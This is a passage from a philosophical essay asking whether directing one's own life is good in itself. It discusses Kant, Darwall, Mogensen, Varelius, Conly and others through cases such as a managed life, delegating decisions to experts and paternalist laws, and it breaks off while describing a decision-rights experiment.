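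This also risks counting her endorsement twice. If the bakery already benefits her more because she endorses it, part of the 10 for autonomy may be for that same endorsement. We can separate the two by comparing her with a second baker, whose work is equally good and who now loves it just as much, but whose parents steered her into the trade. If freedom is valuable only as a route to endorsement, their lives go equally well, but if autonomy is on the list, the woman who chose baking for herself is better off.

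Raibley objects that hybrid lists do not explain what their items have in common, and adding autonomy gives the theorist one more item to explain. Raibley prefers to drop the list and say that people benefit when they knowingly realise, through their own activity, the things they most care about. On this view, Mara's own activity would matter without being listed, but so would the icicle enthusiast's, if he cared deeply enough about icicles and knocked them down himself. A theorist who keeps the list avoids that result but needs a reason to think the second baker is missing something, and none of the three formulas provides one. That reason would have to come from an argument about agency, like Hurka's, or about practical judgment, like Aristotle's.

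## Autonomy as a claim to respect

The arguments from agency, judgment and endorsement are all meant to show that Mara's managed life contains less of something good. She could also object that these were her decisions and nobody had the right to take them over, however well they turned out. On this view, we owe it to people to let them run their own lives, whether or not this benefits them. Immanuel Kant is the most important source of this idea, although he used the word "autonomy" to mean something else.

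### Kant on self-legislation and paternal rule

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), asked how morality can bind people unconditionally. Most practical advice is conditional. Someone who wants a comfortable old age ought to save, but the advice lapses if she stops caring about comfort. The rule against making false promises applies to her whatever she wants. Kant thought earlier philosophers had failed to explain how morality could bind in this way because they imagined people obeying a law that came from outside them. People would obey such a law only if they had some interest in doing so, such as avoiding punishment, which would make the law conditional too. He proposed that people are subject only to laws that they give themselves as rational beings and that could hold for everyone. He called this autonomy of the will.

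Autonomy in Kant's sense is very different from personal autonomy. The violinist who stays with her quartet directs her own life, but her reason comes from something she happens to care about, so her choice does not illustrate Kant's idea. Personal autonomy also leads people in different directions, while Kant expected all rational beings to give themselves the same moral law.

Kant inferred that rational beings are ends in themselves. He held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means, where "humanity" is roughly the capacity to set and pursue goals. In his example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, so the borrower treats him merely as a means. Kant added that a thing has a price if something equivalent could replace it, and that persons have dignity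 because nothing could.

Kant applied similar ideas to government in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He argued that nobody may force his own idea of happiness on another person, and that each may seek happiness in her own way if she leaves others the same freedom. A government that treated its subjects as a father treats young children would be "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if the ruler were kind. Its subjects would have to rely on his judgment about how they ought to be happy, and on his goodwill for being happy at all. According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, the despot treats the country as his property, while a "patriotic" ruler treats citizens as independent people who can decide for themselves what their happiness consists in.

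Part of Kant's case depends on our ignorance. He says in the *Groundwork* that wealth may bring envy and a long life may be a long misery, so only an omniscient being could know what would make someone truly happy. He also thinks people disagree too much about happiness for any law to be based on it. Neither point applies to Mara's manager, who knows what will suit her. But another of Kant's objections would apply even to a ruler who never made a mistake. He says people under paternal rule have no rights, because everything they have depends on the ruler's kindness.

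He even denies that people can sign away all their rights, because such a contract would remove a person's right to make contracts and so invalidate itself. But he overlooks the possibility that she might have the right when she signs and lose it afterwards. The argument also applies only to giving up all one's rights, and in the delegated variant Mara keeps hers.

Kant's *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) criticizes people who let others think for them. Kant complained that it is comfortable to let a book do one's thinking, a pastor act as one's conscience and a doctor choose one's diet: "I have no need to think, if only I can pay". He blamed laziness and cowardice, but also the guardians who keep people dependent and exaggerate the danger of thinking for themselves, when a few mistakes would teach them how. He thought a man may put off thinking for himself for a while, but that giving it up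 altogether violates the rights of mankind. But if the man pays his advisers willingly and they serve him honestly, any violation must lie in how he treats himself.

### Autonomy as benefit and as demand

Darwall uses an example about parents and broccoli to separate two kinds of importance that personal autonomy can have. When their daughter is very young, the parents may give little or no weight to her refusal to eat it, beyond considering how unpleasant the meal will be for her. When she comes back to live with them in middle age, her refusal should settle the matter. Parents who nagged her into eating it would fail to recognise her authority to demand that they let her choose, even if she benefited overall, which Darwall thinks very unlikely.

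The daughter can argue that choosing her own food is better for her, or she can tell her parents to stop because it is her decision. The first argument gives them the kind of reason that anyone in a position to improve her welfare would have, and they could rebut it with better evidence about nutrition. Darwall calls the second reason second-personal, meaning that it exists only because one person has the authority to demand something of another. If her parents persist, they are accountable to her. Anyone may blame them, but only the daughter, or someone acting for her, can claim an apology. Darwall compares this with John Locke's view that in a state of nature everyone may punish a crime, but only the victim and the victim's representatives may seek compensation.

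He also contrasts demands with testimony. If a witness has poor eyesight, we can disregard what she says about an accident, because her word matters only as a guide to what happened. If the daughter is a poor judge of nutrition, we can disregard her opinion of broccoli, but not her refusal to eat it. By the same reasoning, a manager with better judgment than Mara's has more reason to trust his own opinion about her career, but no greater right to choose it for her.

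This may explain part of the appeal of desire theories of wellbeing. Darwall doubts that people always benefit from getting what they want, since they may care deeply about the state of the planet long after their deaths. He suspects utilitarians moved from counting pleasures to counting preferences partly because they felt people should have something like a vote on matters that concern them. If so, some of the appeal of these theories comes from people's claim to decide and is not evidence about what makes a life go well.

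Darwall connects this claim with Kant's autonomy of the will in five steps:

1. To demand something of a person is to assume that she can comply because she accepts one's authority to demand it.
2. The reason this gives her does not depend on the value of any outcome, or of the act considered in itself.
3. To hold her responsible even when nobody has spoken up, we must also assume that she can work out for herself what others may demand of her.
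4. Someone who can do both is able to bind herself by laws that do not come from the objects of her desires, which is what Kant meant by autonomy of the will.
5. So anyone who claims personal autonomy as her due assumes that she and the people she addresses have autonomy of the will.

The argument concerns what people assume when they make demands, and that assumption may be false. A feudal lord who tells villagers whom to marry also assumes that he has the authority to do so. Darwall accepts that people can be wrong about their authority, but in *The Second-Person Standpoint* he argues that anyone who makes demands at all is committed to the view that everyone has equal authority to make them. A sceptic who rejects that argument can say that nobody has such authority, but then could not consistently resent the way anyone treats them, because to resent someone's treatment of us is already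 to demand better.

### Replacing another person's judgment

Philosophers usually define paternalism by its aim, the good of the person whose choice it overrides. The philosopher Seanna Shiffrin thinks this definition misses what is most objectionable about paternalism. As Darwall reports her view, the paternalist substitutes his own judgment for another person's and so fails to respect that person as an equal.

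An example in *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen 2025) supports her. Someone secretly adds meat to his vegan housemate's lentil stew, in amounts too small for her to notice. He may be worried about her health, or he may think she needs more protein to look after her sick mother. He is acting for her own good only in the first case, but he seems to wrong her in both, and in the same way. It also makes no difference whether she avoids meat for her health or for moral reasons.

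Shiffrin's account explains why the hidden manager wrongs Mara even without threatening her, and why an adviser does not wrong her. A friend who mentions once that greens are healthy leaves the decision to the daughter. Parents who raise the subject at every meal are trying to make refusal more trouble than it is worth, since she has already heard their reasons.

The perfect predictor is a harder case. A manager who signs the lease Mara would have signed, and buys the coat she would have bought and regretted, is following her judgment rather than replacing it. The manager also doesn't imply that she is incompetent, which is the insult Scanlon sees in being denied a choice. Darwall's account fits this case better, because a person may demand to make her own choices, not just to receive their results.

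People who rightly make a decision for someone else can also owe that person respect. A defendant has no right to choose her own sentence, but Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a judge who leaves sentencing to AI still fails to respect her, even if the software always agrees with human experts, because nobody has taken responsibility for the sentence while appreciating what it means for her in particular. An attentive judge would answer this complaint without giving the defendant any say, which makes it different from the daughter's. It also seems less weighty, since a defendant would be sensible to prefer a fair sentence from software to a harsher one from a conscientious judge.

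### Promoting autonomy and respecting it

If autonomy is simply a good thing, people have a reason to bring about as much of it as they can. Darwall's case, in which one interference prevents another, tests whether autonomy is also something we owe to people. Suppose you could tear up Anna's application to drama school, and seeing this would shock Boris into dropping his plan to tear up Clara's. Someone will lose an application either way, so if all that counts is how much autonomy there is, you have no reason on balance to leave Anna alone.

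A valid claim, by contrast, lets Anna demand that you leave her application alone. That gives you a reason not to interfere, even if Boris will then interfere with Clara. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, because it concerns what you do to people rather than the total amount of interference. Darwall holds that other reasons could outweigh it, so he can accept that you should tear up one application to save fifty.

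Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply that valuing autonomy doesn't support any such constraint. They can care more about people living as they choose than about people being happy, let people make imprudent decisions, and ignore what others want for them. If a young man wants to leave his village and everyone else there wants him to stay, such a consequentialist will count only his wish about his life. But suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Many say that respect for his autonomy requires letting him decide what happens to his body. The five also have wishes about what happens to their bodies, and pushing him would let five people live as they choose instead of one. The consequentialist concludes that the only difference between him and the five is causal, since the trolley would kill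 them without any action of ours. There may still be good practical reasons for a strict rule against using people's bodies without their consent.

The Kantian answer begins with the claim that humanity is not a goal to produce but an end that already exists in persons, which limits what anyone may do in pursuit of other goals. Kant would also deny that five people can outweigh one, because dignity has no equivalent. But this shows only that the numbers don't justify pushing the man. The reason not to push him comes from Kant's point about using people. Whoever pushes the man uses his body as a brake, for a purpose he does not share, whereas someone who refuses to push is not using the five. Tearing up Anna's application would likewise use her as a warning to Boris.

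This does not cover interference that is only a side effect. Suppose you could stop Boris by closing a road, which would also make Anna miss her audition. You would not be using her, because your plan would work just as well if she had stayed at home. A Kantian could appeal to accountability and say that Anna would have a complaint against you, while Clara's complaint would be against Boris. But if you left the road open, Clara might also complain that you did nothing to help her. Kant says that people should further one another's ends as far as they can, but he treats this duty as less strict than the duty not to use people. That ranking is an additional claim about what people may demand of one another, and it does not follow from the idea that autonomy is valuable.

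The consequentialist is therefore right about what follows from valuing autonomy, but Darwall does not derive the constraint from that. He holds that a claim is different from a value. One reason to recognise claims is that if others may override Anna's choices whenever this would produce more autonomy elsewhere, her control over her life depends on how it affects the total, much as the freedom of Pettit's servant depends on his master's mood. This will not persuade a consequentialist who cares only about how many people actually run their own lives, but it should persuade someone who thinks Anna has authority over her life.

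### Respect for someone who cannot benefit

If respect for autonomy does not depend on concern for welfare, it should be possible to owe it to someone who has no welfare at all. Mogensen argues that it is, using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Warren Quinn. The morality of humanity is concerned with how well others fare, and it covers many animals. The morality of respect recognises the authority of rational agents to direct their own lives, even unwisely. Mogensen imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what is worth doing, forms sensible and well-informed judgments, and acts on them, and nobody has manipulated her. But she has no feelings of any kind. The argument has four steps:

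1. What benefits someone must be able to appeal to her, and nothing can appeal to someone who has no feelings, so nothing benefits or harms Artemis.
2. Judging what to do and acting on that judgment does not require feelings, so Artemis is autonomous.
3. People owe one another some duties out of respect for autonomy and not out of concern for welfare.
4. So others can wrong Artemis by interfering with her, although they cannot harm her.

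Mogensen supports the conclusion with the philosopher David Chalmers's case of Vulcans, conscious beings without feelings. It seems monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a treat. Mogensen thinks the Vulcans' autonomy explains this better than their consciousness does. Consciousness alone is not enough, since a creature that experienced nothing but one low, unchanging hum would also be conscious but would have little or no moral standing. Autonomy also seems to explain why killing a person seems about equally wrong whether she is young or old, happy or depressed, even though some victims lose much more than others.

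The first step is the most open to dispute. If autonomy is a constituent of wellbeing, then Artemis benefits from running her own life, and a manager who took it over would harm her. Mogensen replies that some philosophers who list autonomy as a good mean independence of mind, which Artemis would lack if she judged that she should adopt other people's projects. But he admits that others mean exactly the self-government she has. Her case therefore cannot settle whether autonomy is good for people. It does give us some reason to separate that question from whether taking over someone's life wrongs them, because we can be fairly confident that a manager would wrong Artemis while having no idea whether anything could make her life go better.

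### Servility and self-respect

Kant's rule about treating humanity as an end also applies to how we treat ourselves. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, looks back on his earlier argument that people can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate their equal basic rights. His examples were an "Uncle Tom" who defers to white people as his betters, a wife who defers too much to her husband, and a man with an extremely low opinion of himself. Such people may not know that they are equal to others, or they may know it but care too little.

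It is puzzling how this can be a failure of respect, because if the claim to decide belongs to the wife, it seems that she may waive it, just as a creditor may forgive a debt. But Hill's diagnosis suggests that waiving a claim differs from not appreciating that one has it. A woman who knows that her career matters as much as her husband's can still move to another city for his sake, and we would call her generous. Hill's Deferential Wife moves because she thinks her own wishes hardly count. She also tends not to form interests and values of her own, according to a passage quoted in Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives*.

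Even so, her thinking this way does not by itself mean that anyone else has wronged her. Kant holds that people have moral duties to themselves but can never do themselves an injustice. If he is right, servility is a failing that others may try to talk her out of, but her husband's relatives could not force her to be independent without disrespecting her again. Kant did not apply his own principle consistently, since he took it for granted that wives must obey their husbands.

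Mara need not be servile when she appoints a manager. Garnett distinguishes deferring to someone's will from deferring to their expertise. Suppose a doctor recommends medicine X, but the patient then sees an email showing that the doctor bears him a grudge, hopes X will hurt him, and thinks Y would be best. If the patient still trusts the doctor's expertise, he will take Y. The Deferential Wife, by contrast, treats her husband's wishes, whatever they are, as weighty reasons to do what he wants. Mara resembles the patient if she follows the manager only because he is good at judging what suits her. She would then dismiss him if he began choosing what he wanted for himself.

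On this account, Kant was too hard on the man who pays a doctor to set his diet, because taking expert advice about food does not imply that one's own wishes count for less. Kant's complaint about the pastor who serves as a conscience is more convincing, because decisions about how to treat other people are harder to leave to an expert. Susienka similarly argues that citizens who leave important public decisions to AI weaken their own moral capacities and lose their sense of responsibility for society. That would be a loss of dignity, but most of Mara's decisions are about her own life.

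### From being wronged to being worse off

None of this shows that a person's life goes worse when someone else manages it. Suppose a manager raises Mara's total wellbeing from 80 to 90 without asking her. Neither figure includes the wrong done to her, and she can reasonably demand an apology even though she benefited.

The conclusion that Mara's life goes worse needs a further premise, perhaps that being wronged is itself bad for a person. Parfit's suggested list of bad things includes being manipulated and deceived, and Darwall's account of welfare may also support this premise. Mara's friends would probably want her, for her own sake, to have a life in which nobody secretly steered her rather than an otherwise equally good one in which somebody did. But they might want this only because it is what others owe her, just as they would want her relatives to keep a promise to her even if she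 had died and could no longer benefit.

A further difficulty is that if Artemis can be wronged despite having no welfare, being wronged is not always a harm. One could say that being wronged harms only those who have a welfare, but one would then have to explain why the same treatment is bad for Mara and not for Artemis.

Many wrongs also seem too small to affect how well a life goes. A stranger who walks across a woman's garden while she is on holiday wrongs her, but her life is no worse for it. Taking over Mara's decisions about her career, home and marriage is far more serious, but this seems to be because those decisions shape so much of her life. That suggests any harm to her comes from losing control of them, not from the wrong itself.

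The further premise would then be that directing her own life is good for Mara, which the arguments about agency and practical judgment were meant to support. If it is true, she loses this good even when she appoints the manager herself and nobody has wronged her. The claim to respect gives no reason to think she has lost anything if the premise is false and she appoints a manager while fully aware of her rights and free to end the arrangement.

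## The case that autonomy is only a means

Sceptics hold that directing one's own life in itself adds nothing to a person's wellbeing. They can still think that most people should run their own lives, because people who do so usually end up better off in other ways.

### Liberty without intrinsic value

Hedonists have to treat autonomy as only a means, since they think only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves. But they have strong reasons to leave people free. People know things about their own tastes that officials cannot easily find out, and most dislike taking orders.

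Suppose a ministry could assign careers to 1,000 school-leavers. It would find suitable work for 750 of them, whereas 700 would find it if they chose for themselves. Suitable work gives a person 10 units of pleasure, and resentment at being told what to do takes away 1 unit from each of the 1,000. Free choice produces 7,000 units, and assignment produces 7,500 minus 1,000, or 6,500. A hedonist would therefore let the school-leavers choose, even though the ministry would place more of them in suitable work.

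The ministry would do better still if it interfered only with the 300 who would choose badly, but it cannot tell in advance who they are. A hedonist may therefore support a general rule against interference and refuse to reconsider it in each new case.

These reasons depend on the numbers. If the ministry found suitable work for 900 people, it would produce 8,000 units after resentment, and hedonists would have to prefer it to free choice. The resentment also disappears if nobody knows about the ministry. Even at its original success rate, the ministry would produce 7,500 units if it steered people secretly, which is more than it would produce openly and more than free choice would. Hedonists therefore seem committed to preferring the hidden variant of Mara's managed life to the imposed one, although most people see the deception as a further reason to object. They can answer that secrets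 come out and that governments allowed to deceive people will abuse that power. This is a good objection to secret ministries, but it doesn't apply to an imaginary manager whom Mara never discovers.

Someone can think autonomy is only a means without being a hedonist. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* treats autonomy as a means to effective agency, which it understands much as Hurka does, as making a difference to the world. It argues that nobody can make a patient's agency effective by force or deception, so doctors should respect her refusal of treatment even if it will limit what she can do later. It adds that the psychological damage of forcing treatment on a competent adult outweighs even the good of saving her life. That is hard to believe of every patient, since some would recover and be grateful. Neither argument counts against Mara's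 delegated variant, in which nobody forces or deceives her.

Dive (2019), in *The value of autonomy*, also argues that autonomy has only instrumental value, and explains that value by treating autonomy as a vital component of something more basic. But being part of something is different from being a means to it, as playing in tune is part of a good performance and rehearsing is not. If the more basic thing is good in itself and autonomy is one of its parts, then autonomy is a constituent of the good, which is what many defenders of its intrinsic value believe. The same is true of the view that people can have effective agency only through choice, if choosing is part of agency. To show that autonomy is only a means, a sceptic has to say that people could in principle have everything worth having without it. Hedonists do say this, because the pleasure that autonomy brings could have some other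 cause.

### The refusal to delegate

Defenders of autonomy often appeal to how people would respond if someone offered to choose for them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover used this argument in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977). It has three steps:

1. Most of us would refuse to hand over the important decisions in our lives, even to someone we believed would choose better.
2. If we valued deciding only for its results, we would hand these decisions over.
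3. So we value our autonomy for its own sake.

Glover allows that people might give up their autonomy to escape hideous torture or madness. Valuing something for its own sake also doesn't show that it is valuable, since people can care deeply about worthless things. But if nearly everyone still valued autonomy in this way after thinking it over, that would be some evidence that it is good in itself.

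In "The Value of Autonomy in Medical Ethics" (2006), Varelius disputes the first step. He imagines a woman who badly wants a good marriage and a satisfying career. She has tried many relationships and jobs, but none felt right. She learns of studies showing that people are much more satisfied with partners and jobs that experts choose for them than with those they choose themselves. Varelius thinks a reasonable person in her position would welcome the experts' help. If she refused it, he says, that could only mean she did not truly care about marrying well or finding work she liked.

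Alma's case is a fair challenge to the claim that people would always refuse. *Expert Paternalism* points to evidence that in many cases people prefer to leave choices to others, although experiments have to measure how much control they want and over which decisions. But Varelius's last remark is too strong. Someone may badly want to reach a mountain's summit and still turn down a helicopter ride there. We can conclude that Alma has no other reason to refuse only if we already assume that she wants nothing from a marriage or a career except satisfaction with it.

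### The woman who ruined her own life

Varelius then imagines that Alma refuses. She marries twice and divorces twice, comes to hate her job, becomes depressed and starts drinking. She made every decision herself, using her reason, and had a sense of living her own life. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she says the one thing she can be proud of is that she caused the disaster herself. Varelius says we could only hear this as bitter irony. He argues that if autonomy were valuable apart from its contribution to wellbeing, her answer would be serious.

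A defender could reply that autonomy is valuable in itself but can be outweighed by other goods. A woman who sells her grandmother's violin to pay for an operation may still have valued the violin. Varelius says that this reply abandons the original argument, in which people value autonomy so much that they refuse to give it up even to better choosers. He is right about the argument as he states it, but a defender can replace its first step with the weaker claim that people would refuse to delegate when the improvement was small enough. If Mara would turn down a manager who raised R from 60 to 70 but accept one who raised it to 90, she values her autonomy more than the smaller gain but less than the larger one.

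Varelius anticipates this too. His second character, Beth, is happy with her fiancé and her career, and experts could choose only slightly better for her. Even if she refuses their help, he says, it may be because she is attached to this man and this job. She may also doubt that the experts would improve on her choices, since the studies concern people in general and she knows herself well.

We can easily remove Beth's attachment to her fiancé and her work from the case by supposing that the experts make their offer when she is eighteen, before she has met him or started work. Her doubt about the experts is harder to remove, because she would have to be certain that they know what will suit her in particular. If someone who was certain still refused, that would be good evidence that she valued deciding for herself, but it is less clear how many people would refuse.

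The weaker claim also explains Alma's irony. Suppose her misery gives her an R of minus 40 and her autonomy is worth 5. Her life is still worth minus 35 to her, and it would be strange to boast about the 5. A man who had lost his family, his house and his health would sound equally ironic if he said that at least he knew some Greek, but this does not show that knowing Greek is worthless. Depression also makes it hard for people to appreciate the good things they have. And Alma blames herself, so any satisfaction at having made her own decisions is mixed with guilt about how they turned out.

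The friend's question is also only about whether autonomy is good for the person who has it. *Autonomy and Options* notes that an ideal of personal excellence may be good without being good for the person who achieves it. Alma could therefore be right that running her own life did nothing for her, even though there was something admirable about it. This point helps a perfectionist such as Hurka more than it helps someone who thinks autonomy is part of wellbeing.

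Alma's case shows a limit on how much autonomy can be worth by itself. If self-direction were as valuable as a happy marriage, having plenty of it would be a large consolation for a bad one. But nobody thinks that friends could sensibly console someone in a bad marriage by reminding her how much self-direction she has.

### Autonomy that adds value only to other goods

Raz holds that autonomy benefits people only when they do something worthwhile with it. If he is right, Alma's story is no evidence against autonomy's value, because her marriages and her job were failures and left very little for autonomy to improve. Raz's view explains her answer more simply than the idea that she has a small good she is too unhappy to notice.

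Knutzen takes a similar view of the freedom that makes people responsible for their choices. His example is Randy, who squanders his talents on endless video games that, Knutzen stipulates, do him no good. Knutzen cannot see how choosing the games freely could make Randy's life go better. He even suggests that when a choice is very bad, having made it freely may make a person's life worse. But he thinks freedom is valuable as a "gateway good" that gives people access to other goods, and as an amplifier that makes some of those goods more valuable. For example, reaching the top of a mountain takes skill and fitness even if the climber was coerced, but it is a greater accomplishment if she climbed it freely.

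Knutzen supports this with the philosopher Fred Feldman's "crib test", in which we imagine what loving parents would want for a newborn child. If the parents could either give their daughter this freedom or withhold it, without knowing how she would use it, Knutzen thinks they should give it to her, because it makes the best kinds of life possible.

A sceptic can accept the result of this test, since parents would also give their daughter money without knowing how she would spend it, and money is the standard example of a mere means. Being a gateway to other goods is a kind of instrumental value. The amplifier is more of a problem for the sceptic. A climber who lacks money for boots can borrow a pair and make the same climb, but nothing could replace her having climbed freely, because that is part of what makes the climb her accomplishment. If freedom increases the value of an achievement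 by half, an achievement worth 20 becomes worth 30, but one worth nothing is still worth nothing. So Alma's autonomy could be worthless to her even if freedom is part of what is good in a successful life.

Accepting this reply means conceding that autonomy is not good for everyone who has it, and that Varelius is right that Alma got nothing from hers. The reply also applies only to goods that depend on a person's own agency, such as accomplishments and perhaps some relationships. Knutzen imagines a world that channels people into lives that are in some sense good for them and gives them little need to deliberate or choose, and he thinks the loss of value there would be unimaginable. That seems exaggerated, because people there could still have health, pleasure and affection, and a sceptic may think these make up most of what matters.

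Varelius's own argument gives some support to the amplifier idea. When a critic suggests that Alma's life would have been even worse if someone else had ruined it, Varelius answers that bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own. His example is someone who commits what she herself considers a terrible crime and has no reason to be glad that she did it autonomously. But if only how things turn out matters, a disaster should be equally bad for Alma no matter who caused it. Varelius could say that the disaster is worse only because she feels guilty, which would make the difference part of R. Otherwise he has accepted that authorship can affect the value of a life in its own right, and it would be odd if it could make bad things worse but never good things better.

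### Is delegating a loss of autonomy?

Varelius also objects to the argument from refusal. If Alma is autonomous and nobody tricks or coerces her, then letting experts choose for her is an autonomous decision. A patient who agrees to a complicated operation does not choose each cut the surgeon makes, yet we regard her as autonomous with respect to the operation. If people controlled only what they did themselves, patients could keep their autonomy only by treating themselves. Varelius adds that Alma might even become more autonomous by delegating, because her life would go more as she wants. If people lose no autonomy by delegating, their refusal to delegate cannot show that they value autonomy.

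This objection does not combine well with Alma's story. If she would have been just as autonomous with the experts in charge, her ruined life contains no more autonomy than the life she turned down, so comparing the two cannot show what autonomy is worth. Varelius can still present the two arguments as a dilemma. Either delegating would reduce Alma's autonomy, in which case her ruined life shows that the autonomy she kept was worthless, or it would not, in which case the argument from refusal has no basis.

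Defenders should say that Alma does lose some autonomy. Feinberg's distinction between an autonomously chosen life and autonomous living applies here, since Alma would make one autonomous decision and then leave the others to experts. The operation is different because the patient decides that she wants to walk without pain, and the surgeon only works out how to achieve that. Someone who lets experts choose her husband and her career leaves them to decide much of what her life will be about. The difference is one of degree, since Alma does tell the experts that she wants a satisfying job. But to say that she becomes more autonomous just because her life goes as she wants is to confuse running one's life with liking the result.

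Varelius also objects that defenders of autonomy often describe it procedurally, so that any goal can be autonomous if the person formed it in the right way, but then explain our refusal to delegate by saying that we want to express ourselves and lead distinctive lives. According to Varelius, this explanation implies that someone who prefers a quiet, ordinary life is not autonomous, which a procedural theory cannot say. But a defender can hold that such a person is fully autonomous and has different reasons for running her own life. She can benefit from doing so without wanting to be unusual.

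People who delegate a choice may lose less than it seems. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that accounts of patient choice focus too much on the act of choosing, and that in some circumstances the opportunity to choose is what matters. A patient who tells her doctor to decide has had that opportunity, and Mara keeps hers in the delegated variant as long as she can dismiss the manager. A sceptic will add that the opportunity is valuable mainly as insurance, in case the manager starts to make mistakes.

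In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), Mikhail Valdman argues that running one's own affairs has no intrinsic value. Ordinary outsourcing makes this view attractive. A company that pays another firm to handle its payroll loses nothing as long as the wages arrive on time, and most people would be happy never to fill in another tax return. A sceptic can ask why decisions about careers and marriages should be different.

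One answer is that the only point of payroll is to get people paid. Some personal decisions also matter only for their results, but others shape goods that consist partly in what a person does. A woman whose accountant files her tax return gets the full benefit of having it filed. If an agent courted her future husband for her, writing her messages and deciding when she should forgive him, she would miss much of what courtship is. The comparison with payroll therefore supports outsourcing many decisions, perhaps most of those people make in a week, but it doesn't show that people could outsource everything without loss.

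### Choices that defeat the chooser's own goals

The philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) objects that people choose badly even by their own standards. In *Against Autonomy*, she uses research in psychology and behavioural economics to argue that governments should force people to do some of what is good for them, for example by banning cigarettes and limiting how much debt they can take on. She compares such laws to grabbing the arm of a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. He may be indignant, but letting him drink it would not show him more respect.

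One of Conly's examples is saving for retirement. Nearly everyone wants to be able to stop working one day and live decently. Yet while most American employees stay in a pension plan if their employer enrols them and lets them opt out, most don't join if they have to ask. Conly concludes from the research that they have nothing against joining but never get round to it. Smokers make other mistakes. They give too little weight to the distant future, and they reason that the next ten years of cigarettes will do no harm because the first ten cigarettes did none.

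Conly doubts that education can solve the problem. When she was writing, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked after decades of warnings. Experience often comes too late to help, as when a smoker learns the danger from a diagnosis of lung cancer. Conly also objects to nudges because they work around people's reasoning, and so do not respect it, yet still leave the bad options open to those who want them most.

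A review of the book, *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her position as a "means-only paternalism", in which the government helps people achieve their own goals. She does not want officials to tell people what to live for. She would decide each case by comparing a law's costs and benefits, including the distress it causes, and she thinks no area of choice is in principle exempt from such laws. She denies that these laws are insulting, because assessing someone's abilities accurately is no insult and everyone, including experts, has these weaknesses. We can make good rules for ourselves when calm and still need them when tempted. Darwall would answer that the authority to decide does not depend on being good at deciding.

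Her evidence is a serious problem for anyone who defends liberty only by its results. She concludes that autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for what people lose by choosing badly. This could be true even if autonomy had some value in itself, which her evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose that a man's freedom to smoke is worth 2 units to him in itself, and that smoking will do him 30 units of harm. A ban would leave him much better off, even though he would lose the 2 units.

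The examples also involve little autonomy. An employee who wants a pension but never fills in the form is not directing her life by her own values, and neither is a smoker who lights up while wishing he could stop. Conly's laws would give such people less of what Enoch calls sovereignty, because someone else would make the decision, but more of what he calls non-alienation, because their lives would fit their commitments better. Conly points out that removing some choices can leave people freer to concentrate on others. She wants to be healthy but doesn't want to study food additives, so she would rather someone else decided which ones are safe. People who value autonomy for its own sake can agree with her about additives and pensions.

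They may disagree with her about marriages and careers. Conly opposes paternalism in these areas, but mainly because we know too little about which couples will be happy or who has talent. She recalls that a film studio is said to have dismissed Fred Astaire as a man who could "dance a little", and that publishers rejected J. K. Rowling twelve times. Someone may also be happy in a career without being especially successful at it. Mara's manager knows all of this about her, so the argument from ignorance does not apply to her choices. Conly's other reason is that people would lose a great deal if the law kept them from the partner or job they wanted. That loss would remain in the imposed variant, but if Mara was content to be managed, Conly's test would count in favour of the manager.

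### Distrust and the perfect manager

Varelius thinks we resist delegating decisions because we do not trust other people to choose well for us. He admits that he would not let anyone else make his important decisions. He doubts that anyone else could know enough about him to choose better, since what is good for people varies greatly. When he examines his reluctance, he does not find that he is thinking about agency or self-creation.

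His introspection is weak evidence, because people often value things without thinking about their value. A man who sits with a sick friend thinks about the friend and is unlikely to reflect that friendship is good in itself. But distrust of real managers is well founded. *Expert Paternalism* reports the objections that experts are likely to serve their own interests and are as prone to bias as everyone else. Conly cites research in which experts made worse predictions than non-experts because they kept departing from the statistics when they thought they had spotted an exception.

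People who grow up among such advisers will probably be generally reluctant to let others take over, and that reluctance may persist when a philosopher stipulates that the manager never makes a mistake. A visitor to a tall building may be terrified of standing on a glass floor that she knows will hold her. She acquired her fear of heights in places where she could fall, so it is not evidence about this floor. Our unease about Mara's perfect manager may be similar.

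Ordinary bias could also contribute. According to Conly, people value a thing differently depending on whether they already own it, and everyone who considers Mara's case already has control of their own life. In a reversed case, others have managed Mara's life since birth and someone offers her control of it, though accepting would reduce R from 70 to 60. If she would refuse this offer too, her refusal in the original case may have reflected attachment to what she was used to. But the reversed case is also distorted, because she would have had no practice at deciding and might be frightened of starting.

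An explanation of this kind does not prove that autonomy has no intrinsic value, just as a fear of heights is not evidence that a glass floor is either safe or unsafe. The sceptic's intuitions also come from ordinary life. We sympathise with Alma's wish to delegate partly because she is desperate, and desperate people will accept many things that are bad for them. The sceptical point still survives these replies, because the argument from refusal requires our reluctance to be a response to the value of choosing, and any manager we have known has given us other reasons to be reluctant.

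Distrust does not explain every case. Suppose a registry office named every baby and always picked a name the parents liked as much as the one they would have chosen. Parents would have little to fear from the office, and choosing a name takes no special expertise, but many would still be outraged. Some would miss the pleasure of choosing, which a hedonist can count as a loss. Others would want the name to express something about them, as in Scanlon's example of the anniversary present, or would say that the decision belonged to them. Parents could have either of these last two reasons without believing that choosing the name would make their own lives go better.

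## Experiments on the wish to decide for oneself

If people refuse to delegate only because they expect others to choose worse, they should stop objecting once they know that delegating won't leave them worse off. Economists have tested this by measuring how much money people will give up to keep control of a small decision.

### Paying to keep control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, put participants in pairs. One of them, the principal, starts with the right to run a project, and the other, the agent, may take it over. The experiment has four steps:

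1. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it and pays for effort, which raises the chance of success. The same effort gives the same chance whoever makes it.
2. The principal decides how much effort she would make herself, and names the least effort she would accept from the agent. He takes over only if he has chosen at least that much. It therefore pays her to name the point at which she would be equally happy to keep the project or hand it over.
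3. Her answers define two gambles with known odds and prizes, one from keeping control and one from handing over at her minimum.
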